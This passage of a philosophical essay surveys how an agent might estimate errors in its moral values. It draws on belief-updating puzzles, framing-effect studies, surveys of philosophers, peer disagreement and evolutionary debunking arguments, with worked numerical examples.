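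Critics reply that any faint impression of a word is itself something Haley observes. She could work out beforehand how confident to be after each impression she might have, and the average would again be 1/2. Dorst answers that people can't always tell what their evidence is, so they may not be able to list the possible observations in advance. The two sides disagree about whether rationality requires the best response to one's evidence or only to what one can recognise as one's evidence.

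Moral arguments may resemble Dorst's word search. Someone who looks for an argument that animals matter can recognise a good one when she finds it, but if she finds nothing, she won't know whether none exists or she didn't look hard enough. If Dorst is right, she could rationally expect the search to make her more sympathetic to animals. Augenblick and Rabin's test wouldn't detect the shift if her credence began at exactly 0.5, because 2p − 1 is then zero and movement equals the fall in uncertainty however her credence changes next.

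Dorst also argues from the way political opinions cluster. Nathan is undecided about whether abortion is wrong and whether guns increase safety, and he treats the questions as unrelated. He therefore has credence 0.5 that the two claims are either both true or both false. But he is about to become politically engaged, and he knows that most engaged people accept both claims or reject both. Suppose he thinks there is at least a 40% chance that he will become at least 70% confident that both are true, and the same chance that he will become at least 70% confident that both are false. In either case he will be at least 70% confident that the claims are either both true or both false. His expected confidence in this is at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so he expects it to rise from 0.5 even though he doesn't know which side he will join.

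Nathan could avoid the prediction by linking the two claims now, perhaps because he thinks a party that is right about one issue is more likely to be right about the other. If he sees no such link, he should suspect that loyalty will partly determine what he comes to believe. Someone who is estimating their own error and expects to acquire a whole package of values at once has reason to doubt that every item in it will be a correction.

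### Considerations nobody has thought of yet

Even an agent that learns perfectly can divide its credence only among possibilities it has conceived. A medieval villager without the concept of sustainability couldn't have given it any credence, not even 0. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, points out that orthodox Bayesianism has no rule for completely new possibilities, because it treats all learning as updating credences that the agent already had.

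One proposal, called Reverse Bayesianism, is to preserve the ratios between the old credences. If I thought one view twice as likely as another, I should still think so after a new view occurs to me. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that this isn't a general requirement of rationality. In one of their examples, your partner says she will be working one evening, but you see her enter your best friend's house and conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. This new possibility makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, although you had already considered both of those.

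The same can happen with values. Suppose an agent gives animal weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 the earlier credences of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. It has never occurred to her that a minute of pain might seem longer to a hen than to a person. When it does, she may reasonably move to 0.15, 0.45 and 0.4. She now thinks the highest weight more than twice as likely as the lowest, though she used to think them equally likely. Her old credences gave her no reason to expect this change. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general way to say which response to a new idea counts as conservative, because the new idea makes it hard to separate old commitments from new ones. Roussos would split the problem into two stages, in which the agent first revises her view of what is possible and then extends her credences to fit.

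The situation is different when an agent expects to have new ideas. In a later talk based on joint work with Steele, Stefánsson argued that rationality puts surprisingly strict constraints on how people can expect to respond to anticipated growth in their awareness. Some constraint seems plausible, because if the agent in the example were sure that every idea she hasn't had yet would raise the weight, and trusted herself to respond well, she would have a reason to raise it already.

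She can still allow for the size of the change by setting aside some credence for considerations she hasn't thought of. Without this reserve, her variance is 0.02 and her standard deviation is 0.14. Suppose she sets aside 10% for an unknown idea that is equally likely to take the weight down to 0 or up to 0.6. Her variance becomes 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.027, and her standard deviation rises to 0.16. If she sets aside 30%, her standard deviation rises to 0.2. Counting how often new ideas have moved her before may help her choose the percentage. Her past is much less help in choosing the 0 and the 0.6, because an idea she hasn't had could take the weight to 3.

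## Doubts and inconsistencies among present values

An agent can find signs that some of its values are wrong by adding up the doubts it already has and by looking for values that contradict each other. Neither method requires it to study its past or predict its future.

### Adding up small doubts

Besides his argument from history, Williams also argues from the number of ways a society could go wrong. He asks readers to imagine a society that works exactly as they think best. He thinks it would probably still be committing a moral catastrophe.

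Such a society might be mistaken about who has moral standing, how seriously to take promises, how to punish criminals, or what it owes to the poor and to future generations. It could often err in either direction. If human fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States was allowing the equivalent of about a million murders a year when Williams wrote. If pigs are even a hundredth as conscious as people, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, slaughtering a hundred million of them a year is a catastrophe. But if neither fetuses nor animals matter, then about a million women a year who become pregnant by accident and raise the child may be taking on a life-changing burden because their culture wrongly taught them to.

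Suppose someone considers 15 practices and is 95% confident about each that it isn't catastrophically wrong. If the possible errors are independent, her confidence that none is catastrophically wrong should be 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. Williams considers these figures conservative, because he thinks a full list would be far longer and some of the doubts should be larger than 5%. He also points out that many of the possible errors exclude one another. For example, a society can't be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently.

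How the errors depend on one another makes a large difference to the result:

| How the 15 errors are related | Chance of at least one | Average number if there are any | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occur together or not at all | 5% | 15 | 0.75 |
| Independent | 54% | 1.4 | 0.75 |
| No two can occur together | 75% | 1 | 0.75 |

The expected number of errors is 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 in every row. If the errors are equally bad and their harms add up, the expected harm is the same too. Dependence changes only whether the agent should expect one error fairly often or many errors rarely.

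Some errors probably have a common cause, although Williams emphasises ones that exclude one another. Someone who cares too little about strangers is likely to be wrong about foreign aid, war and immigration alike. Moral catastrophes could also be impossible for some general reason, such as the absence of moral facts. Williams rejects that idea because he can't believe that sincere Nazis did nothing wrong. An agent would have to be very confident in such a reason to escape his conclusion. Suppose she is 20% sure that moral catastrophes are impossible, and her 5% doubts already allow for this. Each error then has a probability of 6.25% if catastrophes are possible, and the overall chance of at least one falls only from 54% to 50%.

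The conclusion is more sensitive to the 5% figure, which Williams chose as an illustration. If the doubt about each practice is 1% instead, the chance of at least one error among 15 independent practices is 14%. It is hard to say whether someone's doubt about a practice should be 1% or 5%, and most people have never had to put a number on it.

### The preface paradox

In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described an author who believes every statement in her book but writes in the preface that it is bound to contain mistakes. The preface seems sensible, given how many mistakes authors make. But her beliefs can't all be true, because she believes each statement and also believes that at least one of them is false.

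The difficulty largely disappears if the book's author has credences instead of plain beliefs. If the book makes 500 independent claims and she is 99% confident of each, her confidence that all are true should be about 0.7%. She can defend each claim and still expect the book to contain errors. Similarly, an agent can stand by each of its values while being nearly sure that some are wrong, and being nearly sure of this gives it no reason to give up any particular one.

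The author has some advantages over this agent. She may know how many errors readers found in her last three books, and she can look up a date if a reader questions it. She also knows that most errors in books are trivial. If she knew only how many claims she had made and how confident she was in each, she could not tell a book with one wrong date from a book with a wrong thesis.

Williams avoids this problem by listing only large errors. Each possible mistake on his list would victimise about a million people a year, or be comparably wrong, so if at least one is real, the harm is at least that large. But that size comes from his choice of items, not from counting them. It also measures harm rather than how far anyone's values are from the correct ones. In his pig example, a person who gives pigs no weight when the correct weight is 0.01 is wrong by only 0.01. Multiplied by a hundred million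 pigs, that error is as bad as ignoring the deaths of a million people every year.

### Inconsistency as a lower limit

An agent that finds a contradiction among its values knows that it has made at least one mistake, without having to guess how likely each mistake is. If n claims can't all be true, their separate probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1, because at least one claim is certainly false and the sum counts cases where several are false more than once. The agent's average confidence in the claims therefore can't exceed 1 − 1/n, which is 50% for two claims, 75% for four and 90% for ten.

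Population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, has many such contradictions. One grew out of Derek Parfit's work in the 1980s, and Yew-Kwang Ng and Michael Huemer later gave more exact versions of it. It involves four claims:

- If everyone in one population would be better off in a second, and the second also contains extra people whose lives are worth living, then the second is better.
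- If two populations are the same size, and one has more total welfare and shares it equally while the other doesn't, then the first is better.
- If C is better than B, and B is better than A, then C is better than A.
- A million people with excellent lives are better than any number of people whose lives are all barely worth living.

Suppose a welfare level of 100 represents an excellent life, and a level slightly above 0 represents a life barely worth living. Population A has a million people at 100. Population B has the same million people at 101 and another 999 million at 1, so it is better than A by the first claim. B's total welfare is 1,100 million. Population C has a billion people, all at 1.2, for a total of 1,200 million. C is the same size as B, has more welfare and shares it equally, so it is better than B by the second claim. The third claim then implies that C is better than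 A, but the fourth implies the opposite.

Someone who is 90% confident of each claim has probabilities of falsehood that add up to only 0.4. They should add up to at least 1, because the four claims can't all be true. The person could lower all four credences to 75%, or keep three at 90% and lower the other to 30%. The contradiction alone gives no reason to prefer either option. Philosophers have questioned different claims. Total utilitarians accept that C is better than A, while Larry Temkin has questioned the third claim. The critical-level views that Beckstead (2013) describes subtract a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding up. If that amount is 5, A is worth 95 million and B is worth −3,900 million, so the first claim is false on this view. But the view also implies that adding people whose lives are worth living can make things much worse.

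Beckstead thinks deep convictions about population ethics are probably impossible to reconcile. He therefore expects work on the subject to be mostly "damage control", in which people keep what they can of their values and accept major revisions to the rest.

This lower limit is on the probability of error. When two judgements assign different numbers to the same thing, the size of the error also has a lower limit, as with Ruth's old and new animal weights. Nadia's principle implied a weight of 0.5 for hens and her judgement about the child implied 0.1, so at least one of these weights is off by at least 0.2. The limit doesn't apply to her compromise of 0.3, which might be exactly right. Contradictions between whole principles of population ethics rarely involve such numbers.

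### Judgements that depend on order and wording

An agent may also contradict itself without holding both views at once, because its answer depends on when or how someone asks. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a test of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was to flip a switch that sends the boxcar towards a single person. The other was either to push someone into its path or to drop someone there through a trapdoor.

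Participants rated flipping the switch 3.2 on average when they read about it first and 4.2 when they read about it second. Among those who rated both pushing and flipping the switch, 24% rated the two acts equally bad if the switch came first, and 45% did if it came second. At least 21% of them would therefore have answered differently if they had read the cases in the other order. The two acts are either morally equivalent or not, so each of these people would be wrong in one of the two orders. Averaged over both orders, order alone accounts for a wrong answer from at least one person in ten.

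Wording had a larger effect. In one scenario, a disease threatens to kill 800 people. One programme will save 200 of them, and another has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. In this and a similar scenario about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of people saved, and 79% did when they were described in terms of deaths. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people may reasonably take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200". If so, the wording should have had the same effect in the second scenario each person read, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that answers there were much closer to an even split.

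The order and wording of the cases affected philosophers, even those who specialised in ethics or said they already had a stable opinion, about as much as everyone else. Half the participants were told to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long to answer, but the order and wording affected them just as much. Schwitzgebel and Cushman admit that this surprised them and that they still expect sufficiently expert people to do better.

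Principles may be steadier than verdicts about cases. The earlier *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of the cases also changed which principles philosophers accepted afterwards. After reading about the switch first, 62% of philosophers agreed that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect, compared with 46% after the opposite order. The later study did not find this effect (59% and 62%). However, philosophers' views on a different principle, about harming people face to face, still depended on whether they had read about pushing or the trapdoor.

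These experiments compare groups of people who saw different versions. If some people shift one way and others shift the opposite way, the changes can cancel out in the group averages. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers also need to test the same people more than once.

### Asking the same people again

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone can sacrifice one person to save others. Participants rated whether the person should do it on a scale from 1 to 7, then answered the same questions again six to eight days later. The two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.66. About half the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average, and 14% moved from one side of the midpoint to the other. More than half the participants reversed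 at least one of their six verdicts.

Opposite verdicts on the same act can't both be right, so if 14% of the pairs contain opposite verdicts, at least 7% of the verdicts must be wrong. If every verdict has the same independent chance of contradicting the person's settled view, that chance is about 8%. Someone who judged each case on three separate days and went with the majority could reduce it to about 2%.

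The participants might instead have changed their minds for good reasons. To find out, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked them a third time, and 241 people gave usable answers. The changes generally didn't last, and people who had changed a rating once were more likely to change it again. Only 16% said they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and these people accounted for about a sixth of the changed ratings. Some of the other changes may be due to carelessness, because people may not take an imaginary shark attack as seriously as a real decision. The dilemmas don't seem unusually hard to answer consistently. Rehren found in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* that answers to two general moral questionnaires were about equally stable.

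People can remove some of their inconsistencies if they see them. In the main experiment of *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people judged five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent, and then judged them again. At first, they gave different answers to the two cases in 62% of the pairs. Their inconsistency, measured by the total gap between paired answers, fell by 23% on average when they saw the cases separately again, and by 38% when they saw each pair side by side. Showing people their earlier answers and asking whether those answers were consistent raised the reduction to 48%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. In all, participants fully resolved 46% of the inconsistent pairs and left 30% unchanged.

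This may explain why reflection didn't help the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, who had to imagine other versions of a case for themselves. But more consistent answers aren't necessarily better. Suppose someone rates two equivalent acts 2 and 6, and the correct rating for both is 2. If she changes the first rating to 6, she removes the inconsistency but doubles her total error from 4 to 8.

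### Treating intuitions as noisy data

Scientists don't expect a good theory to match every measurement exactly, since instruments produce errors. Beckstead proposes treating moral intuitions the same way. He compares this to a scientist looking for the curve behind some points on a graph. A sufficiently complicated curve can pass through every point, but it will usually predict new points badly because it also fits the errors. A simpler curve that misses a few points often predicts better.

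For Beckstead, the points are intuitions about cases or principles, and the curve is a moral theory that relates the value of an outcome to things such as total welfare and equality. An agent needs hypotheses about which theory is true and about the error process, meaning whatever makes intuitions differ from the truth. It begins with a prior probability for each combination of theory and error process, based partly on simplicity, background knowledge and hunches. It then multiplies each prior by the probability that it would have the intuitions it does if that combination were true, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

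Suppose an agent initially thinks a simple theory is four times as likely as a complicated one. The complicated theory fits all of the agent's intuitions, and the simple theory fits all but one. If each intuition has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conflicting intuition is 0.95/0.05, or 19, times as likely under the complicated theory, which raises that theory's probability to 83%. If intuitions are wrong 30% of the time, the ratio is only 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and the probability rises only to 37%. For this reason, Beckstead thinks philosophers are too quick to reject a theory because of a few counterexamples, and should instead judge it by how well it handles whole classes of cases.

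It also matters whether the errors are independent. Suppose ten intuitions conflict with the simple theory, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, together the intuitions favour the complicated theory by a factor of nearly 5,000. If all ten come from a single bias and are either all right or all wrong, they favour it by a factor of only 2.3, the same as one intuition would. Beckstead believes many moral errors are systematic and hard to detect. He cites the history of societies accepting terrible practices, psychological research on bias, and contradictions like those in population ethics. He therefore recommends special suspicion of any intuition that a known bias would produce, even if the person feels sure the bias didn't produce it.

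An agent can use this approach to estimate only the part of its error that varies between judgements. If three cases lead it to give animals weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.1. Treating the errors as independent, it would estimate the standard error of that average at 0.1/√3, or about 0.06. But if all three judgements are 0.2 too low because the agent cares too little about creatures that don't look human, the correct weight is 0.5 and the standard deviation is still 0.1.

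An agent has to use some of its values to decide which influences on its moral judgements are biases, because no moral judgement has been established as correct independently of other moral judgements. A scientist, by contrast, can test a suspect scale with a known weight. Hardly anyone thinks the order in which two questions are asked matters morally, so its influence is easy to classify as a bias. But Beckstead also argues that biases make people undervalue the distant future, and someone who believes we owe more to those close to us may reply that the intuition he calls biased is correct. Their disagreement about what counts as a bias then becomes part of the ethical disagreement that the method was meant to help with.

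### Consistent but wrong

Sharon Street, a constructivist, thinks that what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from that person's own values together with the non-moral facts. She examines this view using an ideally coherent Caligula, who values only suffering. She accepts that he has reason to torture people if that really does follow from his values.

Street tries to make this easier to accept by arguing that almost certainly no real person is an ideally coherent Caligula, and that someone who was would be so alien that our reactions to ordinary cruel people may not be a good guide to him. She can also say that the rest of us have every reason to stop him, but on her view he hasn't made a mistake. If she is right, an agent that knows all the relevant facts and has removed every inconsistency has no error left to estimate.

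A realist would say that Caligula's values could hardly be further from the truth, but he could not discover this with any of the methods in this section. He has no small doubts to add up and no conflicting principles. He gives the same answers whatever the order or wording of the questions, and his answers are the same a week later. One very simple theory fits all his intuitions perfectly, so if he estimated the noise in his intuitions by how far they depart from that theory, he would get zero.

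Most cruel people aren't like him. A slaveholder who loves his children and thinks promises are binding has values that someone could use to argue with him, and his inconsistencies may be his best chance of improving. But he could also become more consistent by caring less. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes he is wronging Jim's owner. Huck could have resolved the conflict by ignoring his sympathy and turning Jim in.

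## Disagreement and the origins of values

An agent whose values are consistent with each other can still find evidence against them by looking at other people. Some people are as intelligent and well informed as the agent but hold different values, and the agent might have shared those values if it had grown up where they did.

### What disagreement implies

When people give incompatible answers to the same question, at most one of the answers is right. The share of people who are wrong is therefore at least the share who reject the most popular answer. Bourget and Chalmers (2014) put 30 questions to 931 philosophers at 99 departments in the first PhilPapers Survey, which they ran in 2009. In 2020, 1,785 philosophers completed a larger survey, 23% of those invited. The table uses the 2020 answers and leaves out people who were undecided or gave some other reply.

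| Question | Answers | Minimum share who are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Best general theory of ethics | Virtue ethics 436, consequentialism 373, deontology 343 | 62% |
| Eating animals | Meat is permissible 847, only products such as milk 467, neither 324 | 48% |
| Pushing a man off a bridge to save five | Don't push 975, push 382 | 28% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible 843, permissible 199 | 19% |
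| Diverting a trolley towards one person to save five | Divert 1,101, don't divert 231 | 17% |
| Abortion in the first three months | Permissible 917, impermissible 147 | 14% |

Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, deontologists put duties and rights first, and virtue ethicists start from good character. If at most one of these theories is right, at least 62% of the philosophers who chose a single theory are wrong, and their confidence in their choice should average no more than 38%. A philosopher who is more confident than that needs a reason to think she is a better judge than the others. Some respondents may already be this cautious, because the figures include people who only lean towards a theory. The theories may also be partly compatible, since about 15% of respondents gave a combined answer.

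Two people with incompatible views can't both be right, even if both are rational. In the 2020 survey, 70% of those who answered a question about such disagreements thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally hold different views.

The philosophers who answered both surveys changed their views very little as a group in eleven years. Among them, virtue ethics gained 4.4 percentage points relative to its rivals and consequentialism lost 4.0. The largest shift on any question was 5.9 points, towards not diverting the trolley, and most shifts were under 2 points. These are net changes, so individual changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. They still suggest that knowing about their disagreement for a decade didn't bring the philosophers much closer to a common view.

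### How large the error might be

The philosophers in the survey disagree much more about moral theories than about abortion or capital punishment. This is possible because rival theories often support the same act. A consequentialist may keep a promise because breaking it would do harm, and a deontologist because she has a duty to keep it.

Suppose the three theories give the same verdict in 95 of every 100 choices a person faces. Even if she has a 62% chance of holding the wrong theory, she can expect to choose wrongly in at most about three of them because of it. Those mistakes could still be serious, because one might involve the treatment of millions of animals. Two people who accept the same theory may disagree more than two people who accept different ones. A consequentialist who gives animals a weight of 0.01 and one who gives them a weight of 1 appear in the same row of the table,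 with the same answer.

Disagreement gives more information about the size of people's errors when they state their values as numbers. Suppose three equally competent people give animals weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Their average error is smallest if the correct weight is 0.3, and even then it is 0.13. If one of them expects the same error from all three, she must therefore expect her own to be at least 0.13. The gaps between their weights set no upper limit on the error. If the correct weight is 5, even the most accurate of the three is wrong by 4.5.

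### Who counts as a peer

Most people who learn that others disagree with them think the others are wrong. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen proposes a principle called Independence that restricts this response. When I assess how far to trust another person's belief about a question, I shouldn't rely on the reasoning that led me to my own belief about it. Otherwise a beginner could dismiss any number of experts by reasoning that his own conclusion is true, so they must be wrong.

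In Christensen's example, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. They have equally good records at this, and neither is tired or drunk. One works out that each owes $43, and the other gets $45. The first friend should become much less confident in $43, and can't justify staying confident by arguing that the other must have made a mistake because the answer is $43.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a similar view. He counts someone as my peer on a question if I think we are equally likely to be mistaken, supposing we disagree about it. He argues that when a peer disagrees with me, I should give our opinions equal weight. His example is two friends who judge a long series of horse races without learning the results. If they disagree about 100 races, and one of them is entitled to be 70% confident each time that he was right, he should expect to have been right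 about 70 of them and conclude that he is the better judge. But comparing his opinions with his friend's gives him no evidence of that.

The rule allows for special circumstances. If my friend says that my share of a modest dinner is $280, I may be fairly sure that the mistake is hers, because even before doing the sum I would have expected an answer that high to be wrong. Friends who split bills can also check who was right with a calculator. People who disagree about animals have no such check, so they have to judge each other by their intelligence, honesty and views on other questions.

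The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that people who split the difference seem to throw away the evidence they started with. In one of his cases, two peers have credences of 0.7 and 0.9 in a claim, although their evidence supports only 0.2. They compromise on 0.8, which is hardly reasonable. Christensen answers that they have responded correctly to the evidence of their disagreement, but have not undone their earlier mistake. When people share a bias, the size of their disagreement can greatly understate their error. These two were only 0.2 apart, but their compromise is 0.6 above what their evidence supports.

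A more practical objection is that giving peers' views equal weight would leave people with no convictions, since they have clever friends on every side of most moral questions. Elga replies that few of those friends are peers in his sense. In his example, Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable about it as she is herself.

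Elga argues that if Ann set aside her views on all of these questions because Beth disputes them too, she would have no definite opinion of Beth's reliability. She may know that Beth is good at mathematics and film criticism. But whether these abilities make someone a good judge of ethics is partly an ethical question, and Ann has set her ethical views aside. She has no basis for calling Beth a peer, so she can't use the equal weight rule to decide what to do.

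Elga's reply allows Ann to keep her convictions, but it doesn't show that they are probably right. She has no independent reason to think that Beth is a peer or that she isn't. The reply also doesn't give Ann an estimate of how likely she is to be wrong about the whole group of questions.

Elga expects people to defer to those who share most of their outlook. Suppose Ruth gives animals a weight of 0.3, and a friend who agrees with her about nearly everything else gives them 0.5. If she thinks one of them is right and each is equally likely to be, her expected error is 0.1. Now suppose a stranger gives animals a weight of 1 and rejects most of her other values. If he is right, her error is 0.7, but Elga's rule gives her no definite probability that he is, so she is least able to assess the people who could reveal her largest errors.

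Elga applies the same rule to a person's own past opinions. Ruth should give plenty of weight to what she thought at 60 if she still agrees with most of it. If she had a religious conversion at 30, she shares much less with her self before it and may reasonably discount what she thought then.

Philosophers also disagree about whether to defer to peers. Christensen's *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty* describes Alma, who is 90% confident that the mind is purely physical. She meets a peer who denies it, so she lowers her confidence to 50%. He then mentions that he rejects deferring to peers. Alma's rule of deferring to peers now requires her to become less confident in the rule itself.

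### Upbringing

Elga accepts that if 99 peers have considered a question independently, their opinions should far outweigh mine. But peers' opinions on moral questions are rarely independent, because people who grow up together learn many of the same values.

In his 2001 essay *But I Could Be Wrong*, George Sher points out that anyone with a sufficiently different upbringing would almost certainly have different moral beliefs and habits of moral judgement. He thinks this is a serious challenge when combined with disagreement. I might dismiss a man's views because they seem wrong to me, but if I had grown up as he did, my present views would probably seem wrong to me instead. Rethinking the matter may not help, since my habits of judgement also come from my upbringing.

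Roger White asked in 2010 whether learning the cause of a belief adds any reason to doubt it. It often seems not to. A woman who learned her multiplication tables from her parents would have learned false ones if they had been bad at arithmetic, but that gives her no reason to doubt that seven eights are 56. Parents can pass on moral truths as well as moral mistakes. If Ruth already knows that people as competent as she is disagree with her about animals, hearing that everyone involved got their views from their parents may tell her little more about who is right.

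The cause of an opinion matters more when Ruth is counting opinions, because opinions with a common source together carry no more weight than one, just like intuitions with a common bias. Suppose nine people agree that it is wrong to eat meat, and Ruth finds out that eight of them simply absorbed the view from the ninth. This doesn't discredit the ninth person, but it means the nine opinions count as one.

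### Street's argument from evolution

All human beings might owe some of their values to the same source, natural selection. In her 2006 paper *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Sharon Street argued that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, and that this is a problem for moral realists. Katzke's summary of the argument, in *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, is that our moral beliefs track evolutionary pressures and not independent moral truths, so anyone who believes in such truths should conclude that we don't know them.

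Street's dilemma is about how a moral realist could explain why we have true moral beliefs. If natural selection had nothing to do with moral truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had led us to true moral beliefs. A realist could instead say that our ancestors survived because they grasped moral truths. But a simpler explanation of why people value caring for their children is that parents who did so left more descendants. This explanation works whether or not parents ought to care for their children. On Street's own constructivist view, there is no independent moral truth that those values could fail to match.

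Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, sets out a version of the argument that doesn't assume realism:

1. Evolution has influenced our moral beliefs.
2. Evolution selects for fitness (roughly, success in leaving descendants), and not for moral truth.
3. True moral beliefs and adaptive moral beliefs are not the same.
4. So a process that is a bad guide to moral truth has influenced our moral beliefs.
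5. Beliefs that such a process has influenced are likely to be mistaken.
6. So our moral beliefs are likely to be mistaken.

Vavova calls the third step Gap. The argument would fail without it, because even with tigers and cliffs, evolution selected for useful beliefs rather than true ones. Useful beliefs about those dangers were generally true, since people who were wrong about tigers were more likely to be killed. Morality seems different. Having as many children as possible might be good for a person's fitness, but hardly anyone thinks it is a duty.

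In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane holds that arguments like this presuppose objective moral truths. Vavova thinks they need not, because an anti-realist can also believe that morality is about more than fitness. For instance, someone whose standard is her own idealised values might suspect that evolution gave her a hostility to strangers that she would reject after reflection. *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* objects instead that the central claim has two readings, and that it gives a reason for doubt only on the false reading, not on the plausibly true one.

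### Vavova's dilemma

Vavova begins her own objection by asking which beliefs we may use to reply to the argument. Suppose first that we may use some moral beliefs, such as that pain is bad and survival is good. Evolution made us avoid pain and try to stay alive, so it seems to have led us to at least some true moral beliefs, although it wasn't selecting for truth. We can then use those beliefs to check the rest for mistakes. Gap is still true, but we know something about where true and adaptive beliefs overlap.

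A critic will say that this assumes what it is supposed to prove. If an optometrist suspects that I am colour-blind, I can't settle the matter by pointing to a chair and saying that it is blue and looks blue to me. The critic may therefore demand that we set aside every moral belief, including the belief that pain is bad. But then, for all we could tell, morality might be about anything, even throwing ourselves off cliffs.

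Vavova replies that under those conditions we also lose our reason to accept Gap. To say that the true moral beliefs differ from the adaptive ones, we have to know something about the true ones. She compares this to having two sealed boxes and knowing nothing about what is in either, in which case we couldn't say that the contents probably differ. Without Gap, evolution's influence on our beliefs is no evidence that it changed them for the worse.

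One response is that we can recognise an unreliable method without knowing any of the answers. Suppose someone who knows no history tries to find out who the 19th president of the United States was by drawing from a hat containing 45 presidents' names. He can still tell that he has only a 1-in-45 chance of being right. Vavova points out that he does know that the slip he draws is unconnected to who was president. Someone who has set aside all her moral beliefs doesn't know that evolution and morality are unconnected in this way.

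Another response is that there are endless coherent moral outlooks and only one can be right, so ours is almost certainly wrong. Vavova answers that this argument doesn't depend on evolution, and that it amounts to a general demand that we prove our beliefs reliable without using any of them. Few of our beliefs about anything, on her view, could meet that demand.

Vavova argues only that evolution gives us no reason to think our moral beliefs are largely mistaken, and she says explicitly that she hasn't shown them to be true. Her argument may be enough for someone deciding whether to keep her moral beliefs, but estimating how wrong they might be requires a figure, which we can't get from the absence of evidence against them.

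Tomas, for example, gave 20% credence to the possibility that his reflection is no guide to the moral facts. If he sets aside all his moral beliefs, he can't use evolution to justify raising that to 90%, or Vavova's dilemma to justify lowering it to 1%. If he keeps some of them, his conclusion depends on which. If he keeps the belief that pain is equally bad whoever feels it, he will probably decide that evolution has made him care too little about animals. He may decide from the same evolutionary facts that his instincts are about right if he instead keeps the belief that we owe most to our own kind.

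### Checking some values against others

An agent can make better use of information about where its values came from if it doubts only some of them at a time. Vavova's dilemma allows this, because the agent still has other values to judge by.

The trolley cases are a well-known example. In the 2020 survey, at least 41% of philosophers said that one ought to divert the trolley but didn't say that one ought to push the man, although both acts kill one person to save five. Joshua Greene has argued that the reluctance to push comes from an emotional alarm at close physical violence, which our ancestors needed and which a distant switch doesn't trigger. If he is right about the cause, someone who feels this reluctance has a reason to distrust it, provided she also believes that physical contact makes no moral difference. No fact about evolution can establish that belief, which she reaches by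 comparing her reluctance with her other values.

Anyone who uses evolution to argue against particular moral views has to keep relying on other values. Kahane points out that this is incompatible with the sweeping argument that Street and Richard Joyce have made. A person can't reject her reluctance to push someone off a footbridge to save five others simply because that reluctance evolved, and then rely on her concern for the five, which probably evolved too.

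Values with different origins can sometimes also be used to estimate the size of their errors. A suitable method is the one engineers use to compare three clocks when they don't know which keeps the right time. Suppose Ruth estimates the moral weights of many kinds of animal in three ways, using first her instinctive sympathy, then the religious teaching she grew up with, and then a principle about pain that she came to accept at university. The average squared difference is 0.10 between instinct and teaching, 0.10 between instinct and principle, and 0.04 between teaching and principle.

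If the errors of the three sources are unrelated and average zero, the expected squared difference between two sources is the sum of their mean squared errors. Ruth can therefore estimate the mean squared error of her instinct as

(0.10 + 0.10 − 0.04)/2 = 0.08.

The same calculation gives 0.02 for each of the others. She takes square roots and finds that her instinct is typically wrong by about 0.28, and the teaching and the principle by about 0.14 each. She doesn't need to know the correct weight of any animal to calculate these figures.

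They depend on the errors being unrelated. The religious teaching and the university principle might both come from an older tradition that draws a sharp line between people and animals. Suppose they share an error with a mean square of 0.06 for this reason, and each has a separate error of 0.02, as her instinct does. Ruth would then observe exactly the same differences:

| Source | Mean squared error if all errors are unrelated | Mean squared error if teaching and principle share a mistake |
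|---|---|---|
| Instinctive sympathy | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Religious teaching | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| University principle | 0.02 | 0.08 |

In the last column, Ruth's instinct is the most accurate of the three, but the calculation would rank it as the least accurate. She can't tell from her estimates which column is right. She has to investigate where the teaching and the principle came from, so here the history of her values does affect how much she should doubt them.

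An error that all three sources share is harder to deal with because, like a bias common to all of an agent's intuitions, it doesn't affect how much the sources disagree. Ruth could look for a fourth source without the bias, such as the teaching of a distant culture. If it gave animals much higher weights, she would have to decide whether the mistake was in the new source or in her existing three, and judged by those three, the new one would be wrong.

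## Limits on doubting one's own judgement

Ruth could conclude from all this evidence that most of her moral opinions are false. But she would be relying on her own judgement to reach that conclusion, so there is a limit to how far she can distrust her judgement without contradicting herself.

### Unreliable and anti-reliable judgement

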